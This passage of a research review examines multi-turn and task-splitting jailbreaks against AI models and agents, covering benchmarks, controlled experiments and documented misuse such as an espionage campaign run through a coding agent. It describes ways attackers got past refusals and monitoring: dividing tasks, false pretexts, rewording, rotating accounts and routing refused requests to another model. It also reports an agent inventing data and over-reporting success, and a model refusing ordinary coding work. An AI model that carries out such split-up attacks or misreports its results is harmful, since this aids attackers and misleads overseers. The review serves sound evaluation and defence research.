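The full experiment would be slow and expensive, but 100 tasks from each benchmark would be enough to detect large effects, especially because each task's results could be compared across several conditions.

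The 93% success rate that human experts reached on borrowed tasks for Li and colleagues already suggests that the decomposer matters a great deal.

### Length without division

Dividing a task usually makes the conversation longer, and that length may be why the attack succeeds. Li and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 70 tasks. In one version, a model divided each task into five to ten turns. In the other, the researchers extended the existing sequences to the same lengths by inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the turns.

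In the warehouse, the first method would split "load the trolley" into separate orders to fetch the trolley, clear it and load it. The second would keep that order whole, but ask the robot to sweep an aisle first and count some boxes afterwards.

Dividing the tasks more finely raised the success rate from 14.3% (10 tasks) to 58.6% (41 tasks) at ten turns. Inserting unrelated tasks also raised it, but by less. The harmful steps were no smaller in that version, so the extra turns seem to have had their own effect. Li and colleagues suggest that unrelated work makes it harder for the agent to keep track of the attack. The agent may also become more compliant after a series of harmless requests, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

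At a given length, the difference between the two curves is a rough estimate of what finer division adds. It does not measure the full effect of division, because the sequences with inserted tasks were already divided. A further control would put the unrelated tasks before the original, undivided request. With 70 tasks and one model, small differences between the curves could be due to chance.

Kothamasu and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, but they grouped their DecompBench results by number of subtasks and found no consistent trend across the seven agents. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that lengthens the same task, because tasks with eight subtasks have different goals from those with four, and the groups with three and nine subtasks contained only one task each.

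The two findings may be compatible. DecompBench clears the conversation between subtasks, so adding subtasks does not lengthen the conversation the agent has to keep track of. More subtasks also give the agent more chances to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each step would finish 81% of four-step tasks but only 66% of eight-step tasks. In 57% of GPT-5 mini's capability failures, the first error came in the last third of the sequence.

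### Multi-turn work is harder to get right

A model can also do worse at a task when it is split over several turns. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary programming tasks, which models should rarely refuse. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 792 single-prompt tasks as three conversations of three turns each. In one, the user adds features, in another, the user changes earlier instructions, and in the third, the user asks the model to tidy the code.

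The final program in each conversation has to do the same job as in the original task, so the same automatic tests apply. Three people checked whether the rewritten tasks contained everything the tests required. At least two of them approved 93.1% of the tasks, and the researchers corrected the rest. Few of the comparisons that use harmful tasks link the single-prompt and multi-turn versions as reliably.

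On single prompts, 51.4% of GPT-5's programs worked correctly and passed the security tests. Over three turns, that share fell to 34.9% when the user added features, 40.0% when the user changed instructions, and 44.3% when the user asked for tidier code. The share that worked but were insecure changed much less. It was 10.9% on single prompts and 10.5% to 14.1% over three turns, so most of the drop came from programs that no longer worked.

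Rawal and colleagues then replaced the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks, which kept the conversation long but removed the need to connect its parts. On one portion of the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single prompt, 58% after unrelated turns, and 38.7% when the user added features over three turns. Some smaller models did slightly worse after unrelated turns, but the models had more trouble combining related instructions, so length alone could not explain the drop when features were added over three turns.

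If the same applies to harmful tasks, a multi-turn attack may get past a model's refusals and still fail because the model makes more mistakes. The attack success rate would then understate how much the extra turns weakened the refusals. The effect could be smaller in DecompBench, where each subtask is self-contained and the agent does not have to reconcile changing requests.

The coding tests are also an exception to the usual fall in refusals. No model refused a task given as a single prompt, but in the conversations that added features or changed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of tasks and o3 refused 0.8%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that safely evaluated arithmetic, then declined when the user extended the request to running Python scripts, although it had accepted the equivalent single prompt. A model can become more likely to refuse as a conversation develops,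 even when the user means no harm.

### The same words in one message or several

The most direct way to isolate the effect of turns is to keep the user's words and change only where the messages end. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) does this with instructions based on AdvBench. One kind of attack tells the model to replace certain words with others, then gives it the coded instruction. The user can send these parts as separate messages or as one. The researchers also asked for the replies in a simple cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil.

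Across eight models, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% over several turns. This gap is small compared with those in the agent tests. The wording hardly changes between the two formats, so the experiment excludes many of the advantages of a well-written conversation, such as gradual persuasion. Multi-turn attacks in general may therefore add more than 3 points.

Similar average success rates can hide different weaknesses. Among the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns, 8.3% worked only in one message, and the other half worked both ways. If the form made no difference, some attacks would still succeed in only one form by chance, but in a large sample these would split about evenly between the two forms. However, the sample seems to have been fairly small, since the model's success rates have standard errors of 3 to 7 points.

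Whether attacks succeeded more often with a single prompt or over several turns also depended on the language of the reply. In published results for five of the models, attacks with Welsh replies succeeded less often over several turns against every model, and the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 58% to 4%. With the cipher, attacks succeeded more often over several turns against three of the five. An attack could fail because the model refused or because it did not understand the coded instruction, so the fall in Welsh may have had little to do with safety training. All eight models are now old, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

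In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, turning multi-turn attacks into single prompts. They took 537 conversations in which people had broken a model's safeguards and combined the user's messages from each into one prompt, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list, or a list inside a short computer program. In the warehouse example, the robot would receive all of the morning's orders on one sheet and work through them in sequence.

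The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the last column, a task is a success if any of the three formats worked.

| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Program | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |

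In the last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, the single prompt gets three attempts, one in each format, while the conversation gets one. The single prompt beats the conversation there on every model, by up to 17.5 points. When each format is compared with the conversation separately, the format does better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in six, and its average lead is less than 2 points.

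One part of the scoring also favoured the single prompt. The judge read only the model's last reply in the conversation, and the reply to a single prompt answered every message at once, which gave the judge more material. But when only the highest possible harmfulness score counted as a success, the single prompt did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. Spreading the messages over several turns may have made harmful answers more complete without making them more likely.

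These results suggest that an attack does not always need several turns once someone has found it. The people who wrote the original conversations could read each reply before choosing the next message, and may not have found the same wording without that feedback. A test that combines their messages into one prompt measures how well the finished attack works, but not the process of finding it. The test also covers only chat replies. An agent that receives all its instructions in one prompt can infer the purpose of the early ones before it acts.

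### Conversations chosen because they worked

All 537 conversations succeeded when people first wrote them, so they are a poor sample of multi-turn attacks in general. Larger, model-written collections have the same problem. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate conversations of two to six turns, tried these on several other models, and kept the ones that usually succeeded. They then retrained the generators on the successful conversations and repeated the process, producing 10,389 scripted conversations that cover 2,665 harmful goals.

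Song and colleagues compared these conversations with single-message attacks on the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns grew. They concluded that extra turns expose more weaknesses. However, a different system wrote the single-message attacks, and the researchers do not describe selecting them in the same way. If a tester tries 100 conversations and keeps the best 20, those 20 will probably beat 100 unselected single messages even if the extra turns make no difference.

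The groups with different numbers of turns also contain different goals. The generator chose the length of each conversation at random, and a goal left the pool once a conversation for it had succeeded. Later and stronger generators therefore worked on the goals that earlier ones had failed. Unlike the 70-task experiment, a comparison between two-turn and six-turn conversations does not follow the same task as it gets longer.

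The largest gains involve a further round of selection, because Song and colleagues measured them on the five categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least. Six-turn conversations did better in these categories by up to 44.8 points. Some of the categories probably scored low partly by chance and would have improved on any second test.

The size of the gap may also depend on which model judges the replies. For conversations with one small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% as successful attacks and GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. Human labels on a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies matched Llama Guard's 77% of the time and GPT-4o mini's only 13% of the time. But Llama Guard also marked as harmful 60% of the replies that people considered harmless, so neither judge was reliable for this model.

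A fairer comparison would use the same generator to write both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks for every goal, with equal numbers of attempts. It would select the best attacks of each kind on one set of models and test them on another. People would also need to label replies to both kinds, so that an automated judge's overcounting of successes for one kind isn't mistaken for an effect of the extra turns.

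## How documented misuse is spread over requests

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of division, wording and planning, but it cannot show which of them real attackers rely on. Evidence about that comes mostly from AI companies' investigations of their own users, along with some police statements. Some of the people described in these sources split a task to hide its purpose, as test builders usually assume. Others split a task only because it was large, or did not split it at all.

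### The espionage campaign run with Claude Code

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

The operators built a framework around the agent. A person entered a target, and the framework used Claude to divide the attack into technical tasks, which other instances of Claude carried out. Anthropic says each task appeared legitimate on its own.

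People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the remaining, tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, the person's share of the combined time was at most about 14%.

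The operators also falsely claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In the warehouse, this would be like telling the robot that moving the red crate is part of a security drill.

This pretext makes it hard to tell from a single campaign how much dividing the attack into tasks achieved on its own. Some of the agent's tasks, such as sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, would look suspicious even to someone who knew nothing about the rest of the attack. The agent may have carried them out because the operators had presented everything as an authorised test.

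It is also unclear how much information each instance of Claude had about the whole attack. Anthropic says that the agent carried out components of the attack without access to the wider malicious context, but also that Claude kept track of the attack across sessions lasting several days and wrote notes on its overall progress. These statements could describe different instances. One that examined a single system might have had little information about the attack's purpose, while one that resumed the attack from the notes would have had a lot.

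At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Many of these may have belonged to the same turn, but a person could not have typed each instruction at that speed. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

The agent sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, so the operators had to check its results. A test that relied on the agent's own report of success could therefore count false claims as successes.

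Most people who misuse Claude for cyberattacks do not seem to work this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, so agents were the usual tool. However, 69% of the accounts had used a model to develop attack tools or other capabilities, and only 6.5% had used one to move through a network after breaking in.

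The espionage group received the highest risk score, 100, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques in the researchers' catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how its framework linked the steps. Adding subtasks to a test therefore does not necessarily make it more like the most serious misuse.

### Splitting a task after a refusal

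Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes the clearest case of a user splitting work to avoid refusals. An Iranian user worked through free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user, to build tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine of ten direct, plainly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

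Tests of divided tasks try to reproduce this pattern, but their results can't be measured against it. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, and ten direct requests are too few for a precise rate.

The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malicious software, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer probably assembled them elsewhere, but could not observe that step. This matches BSD's separate-questions arrangement.

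Some people separate their requests much further. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement. The developer then abandoned the account and opened another with a temporary email address. OpenAI still found the accounts and linked them.

In a group of Korean-language accounts, each account was used for a different kind of task, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a server. The users may have divided the work this way to conceal its purpose, or they may have been colleagues with different skills. OpenAI places many of these requests in a "gray zone" because only the context distinguishes them from ordinary programming.

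A weapons group in Yemen clearly had both motives. Its members ran several instances of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. They also hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude about the failure.

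Even when most requests look ordinary, a few may reveal the aim. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, and claimed that some of the equipment was for civilian medical work. Anthropic cites this as an example of misuse that is hard to detect because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor could have learned the purpose from those briefings without connecting the other requests.

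### Rewording, retrying and settling for less

People also get past refusals without dividing the task. A user linked to Chinese police work asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After further prompting, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for official control. Anthropic says the reports in this case came from a single prompt, so rewording the request seems to have mattered more than dividing it.

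In another case, a company was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia. When Claude refused some requests, the user negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. In the warehouse, this would be like calling the locked room "secure storage" after the robot refuses to enter it.

An attacker may also change the goal. The operator of a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. A test that scores only the original goal would record this as a complete failure, even though the campaign still got something it could use.

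### Sharing the work among people and models

Fraudulent job applications show that misuse can be divided according to how people organise their work. The campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2025 seemed to involve two kinds of operator. Core operators automated the writing of false résumés, looked into ways to track applications, and wrote job advertisements to recruit contractors. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications, and wrote to the core operators about pay and which false identity to use.

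The contractors' requests could look like those of any job applicant, apart from the messages about false identities. The core operators' requests were more revealing because they included invented employment histories. OpenAI says the behaviour matched schemes that other investigators have linked to North Korea, but it could not determine the operators' nationality or whether the applications succeeded.

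Other operations divide the work among several models. In April 2026, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 users received about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made profile pictures. According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

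Users can also get around refusals by mixing models. One platform for life-science researchers identified biology requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Its developers wrote a software test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, but the platform's design would work equally well for someone who did. A safety test of Claude alone would record a refusal here, although the user might still get an answer from the other model.

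Influence campaigns often need a lot of work outside any AI system. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its stories daily on a local radio station, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried them. The operation also forged government documents from original design files. Separately, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles, which the agency signed with the names of invented journalists and promoted through more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X.

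Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI investigated, relied on a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. ChatGPT produced only part of that deception. The text itself may even be harmless. For example, OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had written comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Many people sincerely hold that view, but these comments were deceptive because of who posted them and why.

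### Many requests without a divided task

A large number of requests can come from repeating a harmful task rather than dividing it. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. A program asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. The total was at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

This is repetition, like ordering the robot to put 100 red crates in the locked room one at a time, where each order breaks the rule by itself. Anthropic says the person rotated accounts to avoid limits and detection, and the program's file name contained "fake news".

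Some users state their aim repeatedly instead of hiding it. In an influence operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a standing file gave Claude the same political mission in hundreds of sessions. A monitor could have found the mission from a single session.

A project can also take many requests simply because it is large. A consultant with one Claude subscription built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The work was software engineering, which people normally do in small steps. Test builders who treat every such sequence as an attempt to evade refusals would overestimate how often people split tasks for that reason.

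In an even simpler case, a US soldier used ChatGPT while planning a January 2025 explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died and seven bystanders were injured. Police showed separate sets of questions about explosives, fireworks and firearms, as reported in Scripps News' *Investigators*. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* counts at least 17 prompts within an hour and describes those shown as plainly worded, without the usual jailbreak phrases.

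A hobbyist or a novelist could have asked many of the questions, but all of them were openly about explosives or firearms. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the soldier first asked for the whole plan and was refused. He may just have asked each question when he needed the answer. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, that ChatGPT gave publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities. ChatGPT may therefore have helped him only a little more than an ordinary web search would have.

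### Features a test could copy

The cases differ too much to define one realistic attack, but they give test builders a range for each feature.

| Feature | What investigators found | What a test could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | One prompt, a chain of small sessions, or hundreds of sessions with the same standing instructions | Whether notes and instructions carry over |
| Accounts | One subscription, 29 accounts for one person, or a new account for every conversation | Which requests a monitor can link |
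| Human direction | Approval at a few points, or instructions at every step | How often a person corrects the agent |
| Pretext | Security testing, civilian purchases, or neutral labels for political work | Whether the single-prompt version has the same pretext |
| Retries | New wording, a smaller goal, or another model | The number of attempts and the credit for partial success |
| Tools and models | Standard security tools, with several models in different roles | Which parts the tested model has to do |
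| Duration | About an hour to several weeks | Whether the work stops and resumes |

The espionage campaign needed little human direction, but Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins of 2026. More automation makes an attack faster and cheaper, but not necessarily more harmful.

Duration is also a poor indicator of severity. In one biology case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards had confined the work to weaker models and Anthropic judged the help limited. In another, a user took about an hour to have the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. That research has legitimate uses, and the classifiers did not block the work.

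The number of accounts is even harder to interpret, because an account may not belong to one person. Claude received the poxvirus request through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers from one account. A monitor that grouped requests by account would have treated them all as one user. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners, so the same monitor would have grouped the attacker with those owners.

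Attackers can also buy such access. According to Anthropic, criminal groups collect stolen keys and login sessions and sell them through brokers, both to attackers and to fraudulent resellers. The keys most commonly come from customers who accidentally exposed them in public code, apps or websites. The resellers replace keys as they run out, so one person's requests may appear under several owners' accounts.

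### What the published cases leave out

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish only some of that. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are not typical and it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues had a larger sample, but they included an account only if they knew enough about its activity to classify it.

These two kinds of selection can distort the record in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people misuse a model, and half of them spread a task over several accounts. The provider detects 40 of the 50 who use one account, but only 10 of the 50 who use several. Divided tasks then make up 20% of the detected cases, although the true share is 50%. If the provider publishes all 10 divided cases because they are unusual, but only 5 of the other 40, the published share is 67%. Nobody outside the company could work out the true share from the published cases.

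The companies also have an interest in how readers interpret the cases. Anthropic, for example, uses its biology cases to argue that only approved users should have access to the most sensitive capabilities. This does not make the accounts false, and outside investigators corroborated parts of some influence and surveillance cases. But the companies rarely release full conversations, so readers usually have to trust their claim that a particular request looked harmless.

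Even a public investigation can leave basic details uncertain. After the same Las Vegas press conference, CBS News reported that the soldier had asked how to buy a phone without giving identifying information, while Scripps News reported that he had asked this about a firearm. He may have asked both. An annotator might call the phone question harmless but not the firearm question, and a test builder working from news reports would have to guess what he asked.

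Providers also cannot see what attackers do outside their systems. Anthropic could see only how the espionage group used Claude, and OpenAI could not confirm what the malware developer did with the pieces of code. A report may therefore present one model's share of the work as the whole plan and leave out steps that the attacker gave to another model or did by hand.

In June 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) that attackers would run their models locally within a year, and that AI companies would no longer be able to see what they were doing. This prediction was too strong, since Anthropic was still finding cases in the summer of 2026. But the surveillance platform in Mali already ran on local models, so closing the consultant's Claude account did not stop it. A provider has no record of the requests that such a platform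 sends to its local models.

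## How closely each kind of test resembles documented misuse

A builder cannot tell from the published cases how common each kind of misuse is, but can still compare a test with them one feature at a time. "Realistic" can mean at least four things, so a test may be realistic in one sense but not in another.

- **A plausible goal.** Someone would want the result and would need a strong model to get it. A thief might want the red crate in the locked room to hide it from an auditor. Nobody needs a robot's help to scribble on the crate.
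- **A plausible sequence of steps.** The steps do work the attacker needs done, in an order that would occur to them.
- **Plausible wording.** The messages read like those that a real user, or a real user's program, would send. Most orders in a warehouse are short, and some contain mistakes.
- **A plausible attacker.** The attacker knows only what such a person could know, and can choose among tools. A thief may not know where the key is, but can carry the crate by hand if the robot refuses.

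The table compares the three ways of building a test on each of these.

| | Fixed rewriting | Adaptive attacker model | Designed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Comes from an older list, and is only as plausible as that list | Usually comes from an older list, and stays the same for the whole run | New, and hard enough to need a strong model |
| Steps | Often a detour around the refusal, not stages of the work | Change after refusals and failures | Depend on one another, but a model writes the final sequence |
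| Wording | A model's | A model's, in reply to the tested model | A model's, with disguises |
| Attacker | Never reads a response or retries | Retries often, and sometimes receives a judge's scores | Knows the files and accounts in advance, but never corrects a failed step |

Designed tasks arguably have the most plausible goals. Brown and colleagues criticise earlier studies of decomposition for using questions that leading models answer without refusing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of AI testing with older kinds of security testing, repeats a related criticism that jailbreak research often ignores other ways to get the same content, such as a web search. DecompBench's high refusal rates and its test with a weak model suggest that it largely avoids both problems.

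Adaptive attackers produce the most realistic sequences, because they respond to refusals as people in the published cases did. But MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.), for example, fixes both the harmful goal and the budget before the run starts, so the attacker cannot settle for a smaller goal the way the operator of the Russian influence campaign did.

Fixed rewriting resembles documented misuse least. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* notes that every turn in MT-AgentRisk advances the attack. In ASEval, another benchmark in the same study, harmful instructions make up only 1.8 of an average 6.7 user messages and tool responses. Someone who misuses an agent during a long software project would also send it plenty of ordinary work, which could make the attack harder to notice.

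The three kinds of test usually don't let the attacker switch to another model or do a step by hand, although people in the documented cases did both. DecompBench's attacker, the decomposer, receives file paths, table names and usernames, which an employee might know but an outsider would first have to find. But it writes all the subtasks in advance and never reads the results. In one run that Kothamasu and colleagues describe, the agent misread a reply from a simulated colleague, and every later step used the wrong value. A person who checked the work, as the espionage group did, could have corrected the value and continued.

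### The evidence for DecompBench's realism

Kothamasu and colleagues say that their subtasks are closer to how real adversaries would divide a task, because people wrote the 101 graphs behind them. They also reviewed every finished task themselves and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the candidates for realism. None of these checks covers the whole claim.

GPT-4o divides the finished task into steps without seeing the graphs, so the graphs do not determine the final steps. The categories of harm came partly from OpenAgentSafety, and Kothamasu and colleagues do not describe using incident reports to write the graphs. When they reviewed the tasks, they asked whether each was coherent, grounded in the environment and aligned with its goal. A task could meet all three conditions and still be one that no attacker would try.

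The realism score is the most direct check, but it mainly concerns the goal. The model is instructed to judge whether a real attacker or malicious insider would plausibly pursue that goal. It is also instructed to treat the chain of steps as rough guidance and not to judge whether every intermediate step is perfectly specified. Only scores of 1 and 2 lead to rejection, and they are reserved for scenarios that are nonsensical or have no real-world counterpart. A plan to hide the red crate from an auditor would therefore pass, even if the robot got the crate into the room through a strange series of steps.

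None of these checks compares the tasks with records of attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite three sources on real incidents as evidence that divided attacks happen, but they don't present the incidents as models for the tasks. One of the three sources concerns the Las Vegas explosion, which may not have involved dividing a task to avoid refusals. Kothamasu and colleagues also concede that the benchmark may not capture all real attacker behaviour or operational constraints.

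The mix of tasks is not based on records of misuse either. Data theft accounts for 29 of the 101 seeds but no more than 13% of the finished tasks, while financial crime accounts for only nine seeds but 22.1% of the tasks. The proportions probably shifted because some seeds produced more acceptable variants than others, and that does not depend on how common the crimes are.

A weaker version of the claim is still reasonable, because tasks with dependent stages give an attacker places to divide the work, and the espionage campaign did proceed in phases. To test the stronger version, a builder could mix sequences from DecompBench and MT-AgentRisk with sequences reconstructed from real incidents, then ask security analysts to pick out the real ones. If the analysts mistook DecompBench's sequences for real ones more often than MT-AgentRisk's, that would directly support the stronger version.

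### Starting from attackers' records

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past break-ins. They identified seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing, then used incident data and expert estimates to find the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. Their benchmark has 50 challenges, of which an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11.

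Many of the listed attempts are narrow requests, such as researching a defence organisation or inventing a company profile. This supports the assumption that attackers give a model parts of a larger job, although the list does not show whether they split the job to avoid refusals.

These records are much better evidence of plausible goals and stages than a model's score. However, an outside company wrote the challenges, and they measure whether a model can do the work, not whether it refuses. Rodriguez and colleagues also prioritized severe attacks and those likely to benefit from AI, so even their seven kinds are not a representative sample of what Google detected. FragBench, whose seeds come from 24 reported campaigns, is closer to what someone building divided tasks would need.

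*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that testers build attacker profiles from threat intelligence and a system's own usage data, and update them often. AI companies can do this, but most academic test builders cannot. Kaur (2026) knows of no large public collection of real adversarial messages, and says in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that creating one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

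A builder could also measure a test's realism by how well its results predict models' behavior in real misuse. How lifelike the wording seems might be a poor guide to this. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring prediction for the safe stand-in tasks that researchers use in place of dangerous ones. They suggest, as an example threshold, that results on a stand-in should predict more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone applies them to less similar ones. For a multi-turn test, a builder could reconstruct a dozen incidents in a sealed environment and check whether the models that do badly on the test also do badly on those.

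### The case for rewriting

Rewriting single-turn tasks is less realistic in most respects than designing multi-turn ones, but it is easier to scale because a model can write the sequences and people only have to check them. Researchers also already know the borrowed tasks, so they can compare new results with old ones.

The matched single-prompt version may matter most. Most of MT-AgentRisk's original tasks existed before anyone planned to divide them, so nobody could have worded them to make the gap between single-prompt and divided results look larger. In DecompBench, the same researchers set the style of both versions, so the gap depends partly on their choices.

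Rewriting a single-turn task into several turns can also resemble what an attacker does. The Iranian user in Anthropic's report split the work after meeting refusals, and had not chosen the goal for being easy to divide. Many goals probably divide badly, and a benchmark that leaves them out overstates what attackers can do. But attackers can switch goals when one will not divide, so a benchmark full of awkward rewrites could understate what they can do.

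### Simulated users and real people

Models write the messages in all three kinds of test, and several recent studies have compared model-written messages with those people write. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

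The simulated users made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the details at the start, and when something went wrong, they politely tried another approach where a person might have complained. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages when it played the user. *TRACER* (2026) reports similar differences in customer-service conversations, where simulated users lacked the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences of real users.

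Telling a model to behave more like a person may not make it do so. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Attacker personas have a similar limitation. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gives an attacker model different identities and backgrounds to make its attacks more varied, and states that the method is not designed to imitate what people with those backgrounds would do.

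The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users.

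The first difference is probably exaggerated. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Some of the "impossible" tasks would therefore have succeeded in further simulated runs too. The second difference is harder to explain this way.

The agent's success rate also varied with the speaker. Among American participants, it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test whose attacker model always writes in the same polished English may miss such differences, and many of the documented attackers were not native English speakers.

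All these studies concern customers, not attackers, and it is unclear whether the same errors would make an agent look safer or less safe in a safety test. An attacker model that explains everything at once might help the agent complete the harmful task, but it might also reveal the purpose earlier and cause more refusals. Neat, machine-written messages may be realistic for some attacks. In the espionage campaign, a program passed most of the tasks to the agent, so adding typing errors to those messages would make a test less realistic.

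### What human attackers did in 2024

A test can avoid simulated users by paying people to attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) paid experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were American or Canadian, had a university degree and spoke English as a first language. A minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university.

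The red-teamers attempted 240 HarmBench tasks in an ordinary chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per task, and up to three people could try the same task. Reviewers and a model then checked the successes. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against CYGNET, a defence that earlier automated attacks had never beaten. On the three other defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. Ha and colleagues later used these conversations in their comparison with single prompts.

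These results are now dated, since all the defences protected Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Li, Han and colleagues also warn against treating the comparison between human and automated attacks as one-to-one. The people had several turns, while the automated attacks used only one, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the people lacked. The human attempts also cost far more.

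The study is more useful as a guide to what human testers add. The testers wrote prompts in human wording and knew no more about the model than a member of the public would. But they had to work through 240 assigned tasks, whereas a criminal usually cares about a few and can spend days on them. They also had no tools, and most lacked specialist knowledge. On 43 biology questions that developers had tried to make a model forget, the testers found 30 minutes per question too short, so they were given unlimited time, 240 hours in total. They still succeeded less often than on HarmBench, though someone with biology training might have done better.

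The defences also ranked differently under automated attacks than under human ones. CYGNET was harder for automated attacks to break than a defence called RR, but people broke CYGNET more often. The automated results for CYGNET came from an earlier paper with a different set-up, so this is only a hint that the safest model in an automated test may not be the safest against people.

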